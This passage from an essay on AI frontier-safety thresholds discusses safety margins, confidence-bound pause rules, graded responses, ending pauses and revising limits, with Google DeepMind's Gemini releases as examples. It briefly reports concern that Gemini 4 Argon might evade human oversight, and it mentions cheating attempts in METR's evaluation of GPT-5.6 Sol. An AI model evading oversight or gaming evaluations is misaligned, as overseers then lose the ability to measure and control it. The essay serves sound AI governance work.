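| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 | Google could not rule out that it was approaching critical levels for hacking and biology | New safeguards and a staged release |

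The last row comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the report's summary in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The summary describes "a significant step up in capability" and says the warning applies to the model without safeguards. Google also couldn't rule out that the model was approaching a level of stealth that might let it evade human oversight.

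At least four hacking alerts in a row were false when they occurred, in the sense that the models had not reached the critical level. But less than a year after Gemini 3 Pro, Google thought a successor might be getting close to that level, so the alerts look more like early alarms. Google's documents also give no sign that its staff had stopped responding to alerts, since each new model received more tests or safeguards. Such mild responses are easy to repeat, so we can't tell from the record whether staff would have tolerated four needless pauses.

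Google still decides for itself what its results mean. Outside groups, which Google didn't name, tested Gemini 3 Pro using their own methods. Google's own experts then reviewed the findings before deciding whether the model had reached a critical level. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. An outside evaluator would be a stronger check if it chose the confirming test, ran it and reported the result directly to the public or a regulator.

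### A margin below the danger

To choose the size of a safety margin, a developer can work back from the time it needs. If the danger begins at level *L*, capability doubles every *D* months, tests are *T* months apart and safeguards take *R* months to prepare, the alert should come at

*L* / 2^((*T* + *R*)/*D*)

Suppose the danger begins at a time horizon of 350 hours, as in the proposal for a two-month limit. If horizons double every four months, tests are three months apart and safeguards take six months, the alert should be set at a horizon of about 74 hours. If horizons double every three months, it should be set at about 44 hours. The developer also needs a margin for errors in the score.

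A margin causes early alarms, so it works best with a mild response. Developers can also misuse it. Staff know that the limit is deliberately low, so they can dismiss any crossing as "only in the buffer" until the model has used up the whole margin. Developers can make this harder by publishing the size of the margin and what they will have ready by the time the model reaches the end of it.

Google applies a safety margin to its judgements as well as its scores. When it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model accordingly and adds the safeguards it would use if the model had reached that level. Anthropic followed the same principle, called precautionary activation, with Claude Opus 4.

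### Limits on a confidence bound

A rule can also account for a test's uncertainty by comparing the limit with one end of the score's confidence interval instead of the score itself. If the rule uses the upper bound, the developer pauses unless it can show that the model is below the limit, whereas if it uses the lower bound, the developer pauses only when it is confident that the model is above the limit.

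The next table applies both versions to the 5 percent limit on forbidden answers, using one-sided 95 percent bounds. As before, harmless models have a true rate of 3 percent and dangerous ones 7 percent.

| Questions | What the rule compares with the limit | Answers that trigger a pause | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Upper bound | 5 | 72% | 99.9% |
| 200 | Score | 10 | 8% | 90% |
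| 200 | Lower bound | 16 | under 0.1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | Upper bound | 39 | 6% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | Score | 50 | under 0.1% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | Lower bound | 63 | under 0.1% | 82% |

The upper bound is the cautious choice, but with a short test it would be intolerable because almost three-quarters of harmless models would fail. The developer can reduce these false alarms by writing more questions, and with 1,000 the rate falls to 6 percent. Under the lower bound, a developer that wants to avoid pauses can instead keep its test short and noisy, and two-thirds of dangerous models will then pass.

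With cheating attempts excluded, the interval in METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. If the limit were 350 hours, a rule based on the upper bound would trigger a halt, while one based on the lower bound would let work continue, even at much higher readings.

A developer can undermine even the cautious version by making the interval too narrow, for instance by ignoring differences between graders and prompts. The rule should therefore list the sources of error the interval must include. No interval covers proxy error, so a developer also needs a margin or a different kind of test.

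### Responses that grow with the evidence

A developer can strengthen its response as the evidence gets stronger, using steps between doing nothing and a full pause. The table applies this to the rule that requires two of three independent tests to cross their thresholds.

| Results so far | Probability that the model is dangerous | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| One crossing | 37% | Freeze access and test again |
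| One crossing, one pass | 6% | Keep the freeze and run the third test |
| Two crossings | 87% | Pause |
| Two crossings, one pass | 42% | Pause |
| One crossing, two passes | 0.7% | End the freeze |

This rule would temporarily freeze access for about 146 of the 950 harmless models. If a freeze costs a twentieth as much as a pause, that adds about 7 units to the total cost of 45. The total is still far below the 180 units for pausing after a single crossing.

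Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon is an example of a partial response. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google first gave the model only to trusted security teams, who can use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Google planned to extend access to paying customers and then to everyone else while it improved the model's safeguards. If the worry about misuse proves unfounded, Google will have lost some sales but continued its research.

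A partial response works only if it addresses the danger. Restricting customers' access does little about a model that might attack other systems during training. The developer may also never move beyond the mildest response, because it can point to the freeze as proof that it has acted, even after further tests have confirmed the danger. Tying each response to a particular result in advance, as in the table above, avoids this because a second crossing then leads to a pause without another debate.

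### How a pause should end

A false alarm can cause far more disruption than necessary if nobody has agreed how the pause will end. A developer can shorten needless pauses by deciding in advance which results will end them.

A developer can end most false alarms quickly, at very little risk, by requiring a paused model to pass two new, independent tests in a row before work resumes. Suppose the developer pauses work whenever a model crosses the invented test's threshold once, and 76 of the 121 resulting alarms are false. If one pass is enough to resume, work restarts on about 70 of the 76 harmless models, but also on 4 or 5 of the 45 dangerous ones. If two passes are required, work restarts on about 64 harmless models and, on average, fewer than one dangerous model. The other 12 harmless models wait for a fuller investigation.

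That risk grows if the developer can keep trying. An unchanged dangerous model passes two new tests in a row only 1 percent of the time, but over ten attempts its chance of doing so at least once is almost 10 percent. The rule should allow a fixed number of attempts. After that, the developer should have to change the model or find the cause of the alarm before trying again.

The evidence for resuming should depend on what the investigation finds:

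- If the test was faulty, the developer repairs it and runs it again.
- If the danger is real, the developer changes the model or adds safeguards, then tests the result on questions it didn't use while making the changes.
- If the cause remains unclear, the developer needs a different kind of test or an outside review.

Unlike a stock-market halt, a pause shouldn't end just because time has passed, since waiting two weeks doesn't make a model safer. A deadline can still be useful if reviewers have to publish a decision and their reasons by then. A rule might also let a named official override a pause, as long as they give written reasons that someone outside the company can check.

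### Changing a limit after a crossing

Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a limit. The test may have been a poor proxy, or the ability it measured may have turned out to be harmless. But a company that wants to avoid a pause can give the same reasons.

Google's CBRN alert shows how hard it is to tell whether a revised trigger has avoided a false alarm or missed real danger. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert in 2025. Google then revised its framework to put more weight on the additional harm a model would cause in the real world and less on its abilities alone. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert, although it clearly beat Deep Think on one benchmark of laboratory biology and scored about the same on another.

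The new method may well be better. Google DeepMind used expert attacks on the model and preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices, which are closer to the real danger than multiple-choice questions. It also kept its safeguards, so the change had little immediate effect. But the limit and the model changed at about the same time. If a company scored its next model under both the old and new rules, outsiders could see how much of any change in the result came from the rule rather than the model.

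Several other restrictions would make it harder to change a limit for convenience. A looser limit could apply only to models that the developer hasn't yet tested, while a stricter one could take effect immediately. People who want to release a model shouldn't approve changes to its limits. METR found that companies' policies expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties, but that intention doesn't stop anyone from moving a limit. Temporary changes should expire on a set date unless someone renews them. Such a rule might have ended the muting of the altitude warning at Guam before the crash.

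#### A log of alarms and misses

Scheduled reviews let a developer correct a bad limit when no release is waiting. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. A useful review needs a record of every alarm, including what the investigation found, how the developer responded and how long the response lasted.

The record should also include misses, which are harder to find. Developers can look for them by investigating incidents involving models that passed and by running improved tests on older models. They can also test a model they have deliberately made dangerous, to check that it triggers the alarm. Without this work, the log will nearly always seem to justify a looser limit.

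Even with a complete log, a developer needs a long time to show that a limit is too strict. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless pause, pausing is worthwhile when more than about 5 percent of alarms are true. After ten false alarms in a row, the share of true alarms could still be as high as 26 percent (the upper 95 percent confidence bound). To be confident that the share was below 5 percent, the developer would need about 60 false alarms in a row. At five alarms a year, that would take 12 years, and the early alarms would be out of date by then. A developer that wants to loosen a limit sooner therefore needs to show why the alarms were false and why the same explanation will hold for its next model.
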